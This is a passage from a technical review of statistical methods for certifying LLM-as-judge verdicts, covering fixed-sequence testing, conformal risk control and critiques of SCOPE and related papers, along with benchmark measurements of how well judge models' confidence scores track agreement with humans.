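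Suppose 15 of 500 calibration items have a confidence of at least 0.999. At α = 0.10, the first test then fails even if people agreed with all 15 verdicts. With 22 items the test can pass, but only if people agreed with all 22. A threshold with a true risk of 3%, far below the target, would pass only about half the time.

Taken literally, the formula for λ̂ would rarely certify anything, because it requires every threshold above λ to pass, and some thresholds near the top of the scale accept one calibration item or none, which is too few to pass. The exception is when many items share the highest score, as can happen with stated confidence or vote shares. In practice, the evaluator has to start at a lower threshold, and the choice of that threshold becomes part of the method.

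A safe way to choose the starting threshold is to run the judge model on items without human labels, which takes only computing time, and find the threshold that keeps, say, the most confident 20%. These items must be separate from the calibration set. With 500 calibration items, the first test would then use about 100, and at α = δ = 0.1 it would pass with up to five disagreements. Starting at a lower threshold also mixes a bad top band with the better verdicts below it. In the four-band example, starting with the most confident 40% means starting at 0.9.

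### Changes that break the guarantee

The proof for a preset sequence works because only one threshold, the critical one, has to fail its test. If the evaluator instead takes the lowest threshold that passes, ignoring failures above it, any unsafe threshold on the list could pass and be chosen by mistake. If ten thresholds had a true risk just above α and their tests were independent, at least one would pass in about 65% of calibration sets. Thresholds on the same score share many of their accepted items, so the real figure is lower, but the proof no longer guarantees that it is at most 10%.

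A good ordering makes this less dangerous. If the risk rises steeply once the threshold drops below the safe region, unsafe thresholds far below that region almost never pass, and only the few near the boundary matter. But the monotonicity assumption also allows the risk to be flat and slightly above α everywhere, in which case each threshold has a real chance of passing.

Choosing the starting threshold from the calibration labels amounts to skipping a failed threshold. Suppose an evaluator sees 0.97 fail, decides that the top band is peculiar, and starts again at 0.9. In the four-band example, she gets the same result as if she had planned to start at 0.9. But the guarantee applies to the whole procedure, and allowing a restart after a failure gives unsafe thresholds more chances to pass.

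She can also lose the guarantee by moving the threshold after calibration. Suppose she did plan to start at 0.9, and the search certified 0.9 and 0.7. She may use either, because whenever the critical threshold fails its test, every threshold that passed is safe. If she then moves up to 0.97 to be more careful, the risk among accepted verdicts is 16%, above her target of 15%. The test doesn't cover 0.97 because it was not on the list. If R(λ) never rose as λ rose, the certificate for 0.7 would cover every higher threshold. She does need the monotonicity assumption for this step, and she could easily miss that because a higher threshold looks like the cautious choice.

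### Counting errors among all items

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a method that keeps the expected loss on a new item at or below a target. The evaluator chooses the loss, which assigns a number to each item at each threshold. The expectation is over calibration sets as well as new items, so the guarantee has no error level δ. The method assumes that the loss on each item never rises as the threshold becomes stricter.

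The proof needs monotonicity for its last step. It starts with a threshold computed from all n calibration items and the new item together. This computation treats all the items alike, so the new item's expected loss at this threshold equals the average over all n + 1 items, which the rule keeps at or below the target. The evaluator can't compute this threshold because she doesn't know the new item's label. She instead assumes the largest possible loss for the new item, which gives a threshold at least as strict. Under monotonicity, a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at her threshold is also within the target.

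The share of all items whose verdict is accepted but differs from the human label fits this scheme. Each such item counts as 1 and every other item as 0. Raising the threshold can only change 1s to 0s, so the share can't rise, whatever the quality of the score. In the four-band example, the share is 2.4% at a threshold of 0.97, 3.9% at 0.9, 8.4% at 0.7 and 18.9% at 0.5. The disagreement rate among accepted verdicts doesn't fit the scheme, because its denominator changes with the threshold and, as the four bands show, the rate can rise when the threshold rises.

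Conformal risk control can therefore limit this share without assuming anything about the order of the scores. For a loss of 0 or 1, it uses the lowest threshold at which (accepted disagreements + 1)/(n + 1) is within the target. With a target of 3%, the evaluator gets a threshold of 0.97, because 25/1,001 is 2.5% and the next lower candidate gives almost 4%. She accepts 150 verdicts, and 16% of them are wrong. With a looser target of 4%, she gets a threshold of 0.9, because 40/1,001 is just under 4%. She then accepts 400 verdicts, and 9.75% of them are wrong. The stricter limit, which applies to all items, gives her a higher error rate among the verdicts she accepts.

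The weaker guarantee does not account for coverage, the share of items on which the judge model's verdict is accepted. Accepted errors can be a small share of all items because the accepted verdicts are good or because there are few of them. Whether this matters depends on what happens to the other items. At the threshold 0.97, the judge model abstains on 850 of 1,000 items, and 24 of the 150 accepted verdicts differ from what people would have said. If people label the other 850 items, the final dataset has an error rate of 2.4%. If those items are discarded, the error rate is 16%.

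### The guarantee in SCOPE

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues want to limit the error rate among accepted verdicts while keeping coverage high. They criticise methods based on Clopper–Pearson bounds and fixed-sequence testing for rejecting a large fraction of items. Their own guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, holds on average over calibration sets. The expected number of accepted errors, divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts, is at most α. An individual calibration set may lead to a higher error rate, and the theorem does not limit how often that happens.

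Badshah and colleagues' confidence score addresses a known bias of judge models, which tend to favor an answer because of its position. The judge model sees each pair of answers in both orders, and the score averages the probabilities it gives an answer. If an answer gets a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, the average is 0.75. The score then converts this average into an entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the average is 0.5. For a threshold rule, this ranks items by confidence exactly as the larger of the two answers' average probabilities would.

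To choose the threshold, they use a running budget. Each accepted disagreement adds 1 − α to the sum, each accepted agreement subtracts α, and a threshold is feasible if the total is −1 or less:

$$k(\lambda) - \alpha\, n(\lambda) \leq -1$$

They point out that feasibility need not be monotone in the threshold, and they choose the feasible threshold with the highest coverage. In the four-band example with α = 0.15, the sum is 1.5 at the threshold 0.97, −21 at both 0.9 and 0.7, and 39 at 0.5, so the rule skips 0.97, which fails, and selects 0.7. With α = 0.10, only 0.9 is feasible, with a sum of exactly −1, and the evaluator accepts 400 verdicts. An average guarantee is easier to meet than the one Jung and colleagues test for. Their test would not certify 0.9 at this target even if she started there, because the upper bound is 11.9%.

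The theorem in *SCOPE* assumes only that calibration and test items are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. It assumes nothing about the order of the confidence scores. The proof resembles the one for conformal risk control, but it omits the hypothetical threshold computed from all n + 1 items and treats the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items at the threshold actually chosen. They are not interchangeable at that threshold, because the evaluator chose it to make the sum low on the calibration items, without using the new item.

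A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose α = 0.10 and a judge model disagrees with people on 20% of items, with a confidence score unrelated to whether they agree. If people agree with the verdicts on the ten most confident calibration items, the sum for those ten is −1, so a threshold is feasible. This alone happens in about 11% of calibration sets (0.8 to the power of 10). Whichever threshold the rule then chooses, 20% of the accepted test verdicts are wrong, because the score carries no information about agreement. Calibration sets that yield no threshold add no accepted verdicts, and so no errors. The ratio in the theorem is therefore 20%, twice the limit.

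This example contradicts Badshah and colleagues' claim that validity holds regardless of the judge model's capability. The example is plausible, since stated confidence has an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 in their own measurements on the three main benchmarks. Adding the monotonicity assumption wouldn't repair the theorem, because the example's risk is 20% at every confidence level, which satisfies the assumption.

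The method needs a score that separates good verdicts from bad ones, and enough calibration data. If the risk crosses α clearly at some threshold and the calibration set is large, the chosen threshold will usually lie close to the crossing, and one more labelled item would hardly move it. The new item is then almost interchangeable with the others, and the error in the proof has little effect. This would explain why the average risks that Badshah and colleagues report for their own score stay just below the target. But this control of the risk is approximate and depends on the score, whereas they claim a guarantee for any score.

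### A search over pairs of thresholds

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies the upper bound to a judge model that decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct and can search the web before deciding. The label comes from comparing the answer with a reference answer, which another language model does in the main experiments. The risk is therefore that the judge disagrees with this comparison, not with human raters. The method uses one threshold for verdicts from memory and another for verdicts after a web search.

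Without web search, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses the same rule as Jung and colleagues. The rule starts with the most confident items and stops at the first failure, so it needs no assumption about the order if the sequence is set in advance. The formula has the same difficulty with very small samples of the most confident items.

With web search, each candidate is a pair of thresholds. The paper proves that for any fixed pair, the number of errors among accepted items is still binomial and the bound still holds. But the rule examines all pairs in the calibration data and chooses the one with the highest coverage among those that pass. It doesn't follow a preset sequence or stop partway, so the proof for a fixed pair doesn't cover the pair it chooses.

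*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* concedes this point in an appendix and offers a Bonferroni correction over all pairs, which makes the guarantee valid without any assumption about order. However, the correction makes the test much stricter. Each calibration set has 1,000 items, so there can be a million pairs, and the error level for each pair drops from 0.05 to 0.00000005. At α = 0.10, a pair with no errors then needs 160 accepted items to pass, compared with 29 before the correction.

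The appendix reports coverage with and without the correction, using the small open model Qwen3-8B both to answer the questions and to judge the answers:

| Dataset and target | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, α = 0.10 | 63% | 1% |
| PopQA, α = 0.10 | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, α = 0.15 | 49% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, α = 0.20 | 74% | 30% |
| TriviaQA, α = 0.20 | 100% | 93% |

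*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses the uncorrected search for its main results, on the grounds that this search controlled the error rate in the experiments. The paper also argues, in its appendix, that the Bonferroni correction is much too strict because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that the uncorrected search controls the error rate. Only the coverage figures in the right-hand column come with a proof.

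A preset sequence would probably do better than either. The evaluator could list twenty pairs in advance, from strict to loose, and stop at the first that fails. The argument about the critical threshold also applies to pairs, and each test could use the full error level. A good sequence is hard to find because a pair can be strict about verdicts from memory and loose about verdicts after a search, or the other way round. If an unsafe pair comes early in the sequence, the evaluator loses coverage, as with a badly ordered score.

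### Cascades and reused calibration data

In a cascade, the guarantee has to cover several judge models at once. With three judges, Jung and colleagues give each an error level of δ/3. Each judge has its own risk, measured on the items that reach it and that it accepts.

The proof has two parts. First, the risk of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Second, the probability that at least one of the three risks exceeds α is at most the sum of the three separate probabilities, which is δ. Both parts are correct, and neither uses the order of the scores. For the later judges, coverage depends on the order of the scores among the items that earlier judges passed on, which may be worse than the order in the full dataset.

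Dividing δ makes every test harder to pass. At α = 0.10 and δ = 0.1, dividing δ by three raises the smallest sample that can pass with no disagreements from 22 items to 33. In the TL;DR experiment with a target agreement of 90%, Mistral-7B decided about 16% of the test items, which corresponds to about 80 of the 500 calibration items. With 80 accepted items, a threshold passes with up to four disagreements at δ = 0.1, but only two at δ/3.

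The proof has a gap because the judges share one calibration set. The theorem for a single judge assumes that the judge's calibration items are a random sample of the items it will evaluate. The second judge receives the items on which the first judge's confidence was below its threshold, and the evaluator chose that threshold using labels from the same calibration set. Jung and colleagues don't discuss this.

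The effect is limited. Suppose the first judge passes its tests at thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 and fails at 0.85. The two successful tests involve only items that it accepts, which never reach the second judge. The failed test also involves items between 0.85 and 0.90, which do. These are not a random sample of such items, because their labels helped determine where the search stopped, and a test is more likely to fail when disagreements are unusually common. If the judges tend to go wrong on the same items, the second judge will disagree with humans slightly more often on this sample than in the population, and its threshold will be too strict. If the second judge is often right where the first is wrong, it will disagree less often on the sample, and the true probability of exceeding α could be higher than the proof allows.

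An evaluator can close this gap by using a separate part of the calibration set for each judge. Once the first judge's threshold is fixed, the second part is a fresh sample, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. But with 500 labelled items and three judges, each part has only about 167 items, and later judges can use only the items in their part that earlier judges pass to them.

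## Simulations and benchmark measurements of the ordering

The practical value of fixed-sequence testing depends on how well real judge models' confidence orders their verdicts by risk of disagreeing with humans. Simulations and benchmark measurements show that this ordering is often weak. A reversal near the top of the confidence scale is the dangerous case, but there is less evidence for it because many of the reported reversals could be due to small numbers of items.

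### Noise added to the true probability of agreement

Jin and colleagues simulate a judge whose confidence is a noisy version of the truth. Each item has a difficulty that determines p, the probability that the judge agrees with people, and a random draw with that probability decides whether they do agree. The confidence score is

$$s = p + \sigma \varepsilon$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where ε is random noise and σ sets its size. For each σ, they compute the item ranking loss and the agreement rate above each threshold on a grid, and count how often this rate drops from one threshold to the next.

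Over 10,000 trials, more noise increased both the ranking loss and the number of drops, which Jin and colleagues count as violations of monotonicity. They conclude that training a score to reduce the ranking loss should also make it more monotone.

If the noise is Gaussian, as the notation suggests, the drops do not violate the assumption. Under Gaussian noise, the average of p among items with score s satisfies

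$$\frac{d}{ds}\, \mathbb{E}[p \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p \mid s)}{\sigma^2}$$

A variance is never negative, so expected agreement never falls as the score rises, however large σ is. The cutoff only merges neighbouring scores at each end, without changing the order. Therefore, neither pointwise risk nor threshold risk ever rises with confidence. With unlimited items, there would be no drops at any noise level.

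The drops must then come from sampling error. Suppose 400 items pass one threshold and 350 of them pass the next. If true agreement is 80% among the 50 items in between and 90% among the rest, the measured rate will fall at the higher threshold in about 4% of samples. Noise brings the two groups' true agreement rates closer together. If they are 84% and 86%, the measured rate falls in about 36% of samples, although the true rate still rises. Averaging the number of drops over thousands of trials precisely estimates how often chance produces them, but removing them would require averaging the curves before counting.

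The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that a score that separates good and bad verdicts poorly gives a jagged curve in a small sample, such as an evaluator's 500 calibration items. It doesn't show that a lower ranking loss means a better order at high confidence. In the invented examples earlier, the four-band score had the lower ranking loss but the wrong order at the top. To produce a true reversal, the simulation would need errors that raise the scores of particular kinds of items, such as a bias towards long answers.

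### More candidates to choose from

Li and colleagues study a judge that picks the best of up to 20 answers. They argue that the monotonicity assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the number of answers grows, because the judge has to divide a total probability of 1 among more of them. This lowers the confidence score, which is the probability of the top answer.

But dilution alone can't change the order of the items. If going from two candidates to twenty halved every score, the evaluator would need a lower threshold, but the items would stay in the same order. The order changes only if some items lose more confidence than others, for reasons that don't match their risk.

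The paper's appendix describes a simulation in which this can happen. The human-preferred answer has a positive quality that varies by item. Each other answer has a 20% chance of being competitive, in which case its quality is 60% to 100% of the preferred answer's, minus 0.2. Otherwise its quality is negative. Twenty-five simulated annotators perceive these qualities with random errors, which are larger on difficult items, and some annotators respond more weakly to quality than others. The simulation converts each annotator's perceptions into probabilities, averages each answer's probability across annotators, and takes the largest average as the confidence score.

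Li and colleagues ran 20,000 items each for m = 2, 5, 10 and 20, and found that the relationship between confidence and agreement deteriorated as m grew. They identify competitive answers as a key cause. The average number of competitive answers per item rises from 0.2 at m = 2 to 3.8 at m = 20, and the share of items with none falls from 80% to about 1.4%.

With more than two possible answers, confidence no longer determines how far the top answer is ahead. With two answers, a score of 0.70 always means that the other answer got 0.30. With twenty, a judge could give the top answer 0.40 and each of the others about 0.03, which is a clear lead. On another item, it could give the top two answers 0.45 and 0.42, which is nearly a tie. The second item has higher confidence but also a higher risk of disagreeing with humans. Strong rival answers don't necessarily spoil the order, though, because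 they lower confidence as they raise risk.

Another simulation result fits this explanation. At m = 20, the same confidence score still tracks whether the human-preferred answer is among the judge's top three. The judge mostly finds the right group of answers and then confuses those of similar quality.

The simulation leaves out shared bias, although real judge models can make the same mistake in every reading. In the simulation, the human-preferred answer always has the highest quality and the annotators' errors are independent, so wrong verdicts come only from noise. For a wrong answer to reach an average probability of 0.80, it would have to lead the right one by an average of at least 0.60 over 25 independent readings. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most about 1% for any given wrong answer.

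### Pairwise verdicts from three judge models

Jung and colleagues compared three confidence scores on AlpacaEval and TL;DR, leaving out ties. In the table, a higher AUROC and a lower expected calibration error (ECE) are better.

| Judge | Score | AUROC, AlpacaEval | ECE, AlpacaEval | AUROC, TL;DR | ECE, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 0.642 | 0.217 | 0.731 | 0.196 |
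| GPT-4-turbo | Stated confidence | 0.550 | 0.215 | 0.548 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated Annotators | 0.723 | 0.095 | 0.755 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Token probability | 0.581 | 0.293 | 0.653 | 0.228 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Stated confidence | 0.505 | 0.306 | 0.607 | 0.211 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Simulated Annotators | 0.632 | 0.058 | 0.704 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.457 | 0.374 | 0.613 | 0.306 |
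| Mistral-7B | Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.414 | 0.578 | 0.335 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated Annotators | 0.632 | 0.075 | 0.654 | 0.103 |

Two of the AUROC values are below 0.5, both for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval. The AUROC for its token probability is 0.457, so verdicts people disagreed with tended to score higher than those they agreed with. Raising the acceptance threshold on such a score would generally lower the rate of human agreement among the accepted verdicts.

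The reversal may not be a stable property of the model. With 500 items and an uninformative score, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.027, so 0.490 is indistinguishable from 0.5 and 0.457 is only 1.6 standard errors below it. Jin and colleagues also measured Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval and got 0.580 for token probability and 0.563 for stated confidence. The two groups may have used different items or prompts. Different prompts are a plausible explanation because Kim and Kang found that token probabilities depend on the prompt. Either way, an evaluator can't look up whether a judge's scores are in the right order and has to measure it in her own setup.

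Stated confidence only weakly predicts disagreement with humans, even for GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of the three judges. Its AUROC is 0.55 on both datasets, the same as in the earlier five-band example, where no threshold brought the risk below 16%. On TL;DR, the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence was more informative than GPT-4-turbo's.

The calibration errors also indicate how many scores were near the top of the scale. People agreed with 61.8% of Mistral-7B's verdicts on AlpacaEval, and the ECE of its token probability was 0.374. If the token probability exceeded the rate of human agreement in every bin, it averaged 0.618 + 0.374, or about 0.99. At most 8% of the verdicts could then have scored below 0.90, so a threshold of 0.90 would have accepted nearly all of them.

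Mistral-7B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.414, higher than the 0.382 it would have had if the judge had claimed complete certainty every time. In some bins, people must therefore have agreed with its verdicts more often than its stated confidence implied, although it was overconfident about many other verdicts.

### Why prompts with examples help

Simulated Annotators has the highest AUROC for every judge and dataset in the table. To test whether this advantage comes from the human preferences in the prompts, Jung and colleagues kept the example items but replaced their labels with coin flips.

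On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo reached an AUROC of 0.642 with plain token probability, 0.705 with random labels and 0.723 with real labels, so more than three quarters of the gain didn't require real preferences. Varying the prompt may be enough to expose verdicts that change easily. On TL;DR, the AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.734 with random labels and to 0.755 with real labels, so most of the gain there came from the real preferences.

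Varying the runs through written reasoning was less effective. Jung and colleagues had Mistral-7B write twenty chains of thought for each item before giving its verdict. The token probability averaged over these runs had an AUROC of 0.527 on AlpacaEval and 0.637 on TL;DR. A score based on how similarly the twenty texts were worded had AUROCs of 0.478 and 0.520. Semantic entropy, which groups the texts by meaning and measures how the probability is spread over the groups, scored highest of the three, at 0.572 and 0.650. On TL;DR this nearly equals Simulated Annotators, but it takes twenty long texts instead of five short verdicts. Mistral-7B was not trained specifically to reason, so these results may not carry over to models that were.

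### Differences between datasets

Jin and colleagues measured item ranking loss on two more datasets. HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot responses that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Chatbot Arena contains users' choices between two chatbots' answers. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for token probability and the second is for Simulated Annotators. A loss of 0.5 means the score is uninformative. The judges are open models whose names include their size in billions of parameters.

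| Judge | HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval | TL;DR | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.44 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

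With token probability, HH-RLHF is the worst dataset for all five judges and Chatbot Arena is the best. Jin and colleagues measured stated confidence only for the two smallest judges, and it gives the same result. With Simulated Annotators, Chatbot Arena is still the best, but HH-RLHF is no longer the worst for any judge.

On HH-RLHF, a single prompt with one annotator's examples brings most of the improvement. It lowers Mistral-7B's loss from 0.476 to 0.380, compared with 0.399 when averaging over five annotators, and brings at least 80% of the full gain for the three largest judges. The examples may help because they show the judge how the annotators weighed harmlessness against helpfulness, which a general instruction to pick the better response doesn't specify.

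Ties don't seem to distort these losses, because the loss and the AUROC add up to almost exactly 1 in the tables, even for stated confidence. If the computation had counted many ties as correct, the sum would be clearly lower.

Larger judges order their verdicts better, but the gain depends on the dataset. From Mistral-7B to Qwen2.5-72B, the loss for token probability falls by 0.09 on Chatbot Arena and by only 0.02 on AlpacaEval. Extending this trend to the closed models of 2025 and 2026 would be risky, because Jung and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Li and colleagues tested no closed judge newer than the GPT-4 generation. The first two groups tested stated confidence on four judges between them (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B), and the third did not test it.

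### Plots of agreement against confidence

Jin and colleagues also plot agreement against confidence, which can reveal misordering among the most confident verdicts that AUROC and item ranking loss miss. One pair of plots uses the data of Jung and colleagues and 500 additional AlpacaEval examples, and sorts GPT-4's verdicts into bins by token probability and by Simulated Annotators. For both scores, the agreement rate does not always rise from one bin to the next, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence against the assumption.

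With 500 examples, such dips are hard to interpret. If the examples were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would contain 50, and an agreement rate of 80% would have a standard error of 5.7 points. The difference between two neighbouring bins would have a standard error of 8 points. A dip of that size could easily occur by chance, and with nine pairs of neighbours, at least one dip is likely even if true agreement rises with confidence. Scores also tend to cluster at the high end, which leaves fewer examples for the lower bins.

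Another plot shows the agreement rate above each threshold for Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, which corresponds directly to threshold risk. With Simulated Annotators, the curve is not monotone, though sample size matters here too. Of the four datasets, Chatbot Arena is the one where this judge and score have the lowest item ranking loss. The thresholds can therefore look misordered even where overall separation is best, which is hard to reconcile with using ranking loss as a proxy for monotonicity.

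### Measurements with many candidates

Li and colleagues also tested real judges with 5, 10 and 20 candidate answers, using about 3,000 items for each combination of dataset and number of candidates. The confidence score is the top answer's average probability under Simulated Annotators. The table gives the curve ranking loss, which counts pairs of thresholds that are out of order.

| Judge | TL;DR, m = 5 | TL;DR, m = 20 | Chatbot Arena, m = 5 | Chatbot Arena, m = 20 |
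|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

On all four datasets, every judge's loss rises with the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the two smallest judges have losses close to 0.5, which Li and colleagues describe as random ordering.

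A confidence score can still be informative when the order of thresholds is random. With ten candidates, Llama-3-8B picks the human-preferred answer on 31% of the Chatbot Arena items. When Li and colleagues calibrate a threshold on its confidence score, they accept 21% of the items on average, and the model picks the human-preferred answer on 74% of those. The curve ranking loss in the same setting is 0.35. Since agreement rises steeply over most of the items, the disorder is probably concentrated at the higher thresholds, where few items remain.

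Li and colleagues make this more likely by spacing 20 thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest observed scores, regardless of how many items lie between them. If only 30 items pass a threshold and the true agreement rate is 90%, the measured rate has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. With 300 items, it would be 1.7 points. Suppose that 300 items pass one threshold with a true agreement rate of 88%, and 30 of them pass a higher one with a true rate of 90%. In about 35% of samples, the measured rate will be lower at the higher threshold.

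If the grid includes the highest observed score, only items with exactly that score pass the highest threshold, and there may be only one. If the judge is wrong on that item, the agreement rate there is 0%, which is lower than at any other threshold unless that one is also at 0%. Up to 19 of the 190 pairs of thresholds are then out of order, so one item can add 0.10 to the loss.

Sampling error could also explain part of the increase with m. If few items have a clear winner when there are many candidates, as in the simulation, a few high scores widen the range of scores, and more of the 20 thresholds fall where there are hardly any items. This would affect every judge in the same direction, so the regularity of the increase doesn't rule it out. A better test would set thresholds by coverage, for example at the most confident 5%, 10% and 15% of items, which would leave at least 150 of the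 3,000 items above each threshold.

How the items were built is another possible cause. No annotator compared all the candidates. Li and colleagues started from datasets of pairwise comparisons and used the most often preferred response as the correct answer. Where a question had too few responses, they told other language models to write more in the style of a response that people had not preferred, so that the added responses would not be better than the correct answer. If some were better anyway, a judge that confidently picked one would count as wrong, and this would happen more often with more candidates.

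The datasets rank differently on curve ranking loss than on item ranking loss. With 20 candidates, Chatbot Arena has the highest curve ranking loss for all six judges and HH-RLHF the lowest. In the pairwise measurements, Chatbot Arena has the lowest item ranking loss for every judge. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a dataset with good separation also has well-ordered thresholds.

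### How a bias produces confident errors

Random errors mostly flatten the curve. A reversal at the top requires a judge that is confidently wrong about a certain kind of item. The known biases of judge models can cause such a reversal, depending on how those biases vary between items.

Token probability depends on the difference between the logits of A and B. Suppose this difference equals the quality difference as people see it, positive if A is better, plus a bias towards the answer shown first, here A. If the bias is always 1.5, the judge wrongly chooses A when people prefer B by less than 1.5. Its confidence in these wrong verdicts never exceeds 0.82, the probability for a logit difference of 1.5, so a threshold above 0.82 removes all of them. A constant bias of moderate size thus causes errors at low and medium confidence, and raising the threshold filters them out.

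Suppose the judge favours long answers, with a bias of 4 on the few items where A is much longer than B and zero on the others. If people slightly prefer B on one of these few items, with a quality difference of −0.5, the judge still chooses A with a confidence of 0.97. If quality differences on the other items rarely exceed 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88, the items where A is much longer will mostly have the highest confidences. Raising the threshold to 0.95 keeps these items and discards most of the good verdicts.

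Running the judge several times doesn't necessarily reveal a bias toward long answers. Simulated Annotators changes the examples in the prompt between runs, but the answers' lengths stay the same. Averaging over both orders of the answers, as Badshah and colleagues do, counteracts a preference for the first position but not for longer answers.

### Errors shared by a panel of judges

Using different models as judges helps only if they don't share the bias. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*) studied panels of judge models that decide by majority vote. They warn that judges may agree for the same wrong reason, since they may have learned from overlapping texts and had similar preference training. They use the term "correlation collapse" for cases where a panel looks confident because its members share a bias.

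Their largest test on human preferences uses 17 judges and 17,325 items from Chatbot Arena. The majority vote was wrong on 34.3% of the test items. The entropy of the panel's average probability ranked these errors with an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.625 for the entropy of the votes, which ignores how strongly each judge leans. On the half of the items with the lowest entropy, where the panel was most confident, the error rate was 22.9% using the average probability and 25.2% using the votes.

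The same scores work better on questions with a factual answer. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions, the majority of a 17-judge panel was wrong on 23.0% of the items, and the entropy of the average probability predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.787. The error rate in the more confident half of the items was 7.9%, about a third of the overall rate, whereas on Chatbot Arena the more confident half had an error rate two thirds of the overall rate there. Good results on factual benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that confidence tracks disagreement about preferences.

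Ba and colleagues propose a risk score, SCUR, that needs no human labels. They fit a statistical model to the judges' probabilities and use it to predict each judge's probability from those of the other judges. The risk score combines three signals:

- how close the panel's average predicted probability is to 0.5
- how far each judge's own probability departs from the prediction, with some weight on how uncertain the judge is
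- how much the predicted probabilities change under different conditions, such as a swapped answer order or a stricter grading instruction

Each signal becomes a percentile relative to a reference set of unlabelled items. If the percentiles, as fractions, are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the score is

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \bigl[(1 - z_1)(1 - z_2)(1 - z_3)\bigr]^{1/3}$$

One very high percentile is enough to make the score high. SCUR gave a modest improvement on Chatbot Arena, raising the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.696 and lowering the error rate in the safer half of verdicts from 22.9% to 19.5%.

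When at least 80% of the judges agree on an item, measures of disagreement provide little information. On such items, SCUR separated right from wrong verdicts better than the other scores on all five benchmarks, although two of the benchmarks have too few test items for a firm comparison. Ba and colleagues describe one Chatbot Arena item on which all the judges chose answer A, so it would have passed any threshold based on votes, but the human label was B. The first two signals were unremarkable, at the 65th and 48th percentiles, but the panel's probabilities were among the most sensitive in the reference set to the order of the answers.

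On Chatbot Arena, the SCUR scores ordered the test items correctly at a coarse scale. When Ba and colleagues divided the items into five groups of increasing risk score, the error rate rose from each group to the next. Each group has about 690 items, so an error rate of 20% has a standard error of only 1.5 points within a single test set, and chance is a smaller concern than in the plots above. But five groups are too few to show whether the ordering holds among the items with the lowest risk scores. The lowest-scoring 5%, about 170 items in each test set, could have a higher error rate than the rest of their group and barely change the group's average.

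## Tests of the guarantees on repeated data splits

To test a guarantee on real labels, researchers randomly split a labelled dataset, choose a confidence threshold on one part (the calibration set), and measure how often people agree with the accepted verdicts in the other (the test set). They repeat this many times and report the guarantee success rate, which is the share of splits where agreement on the accepted test items reaches the target. Jung et al., Jin et al. and Li et al. all use 1,000 splits and an error level δ of 0.1, so a valid method should succeed on at least 90% of splits.

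In Jung and colleagues' own experiments, their method meets its guarantee on three datasets. Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues find that it often falls far short, and both groups attribute this to confidence scores that don't correctly rank answers by their risk of disagreeing with humans. But poor ranking can't explain the worst results, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

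### What the success rate measures

The theorem limits how often the chosen threshold has a true risk above α. The success rate instead depends on how often the observed disagreement rate in a finite test set is above α. At α = 0.15, a threshold with a true risk of 14% is safe. But if it accepts 300 items in each test set, the observed disagreement rate will exceed 15% in about 28% of test sets.

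A normal approximation gives the size of this effect. Suppose the search stops where the upper confidence bound just meets α. With δ = 0.1, the observed disagreement rate on the accepted calibration items is then about α − 1.28s, where s is the standard error of that rate. If the search accepts n calibration items and m test items, the test rate differs from the calibration rate by chance, with a standard error of s√(1 + n/m). The split succeeds if the test rate exceeds the calibration rate by no more than 1.28s, so

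$$\text{success rate} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.28}{\sqrt{1 + n/m}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal numbers of accepted items in both parts, this is Φ(0.906), or about 82%. It rises to 87% if the test set has three times as many accepted items and to 89% with nine times as many. A valid 90% guarantee can therefore have a success rate of 82%. The formula is only a guide, because a search that stops early, at a threshold with a risk well below α, will succeed more often.

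Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets are finite and that the success rate is an empirical check that does not measure the true probability exactly. They still compare it with 90%, although they split their data into equal halves.

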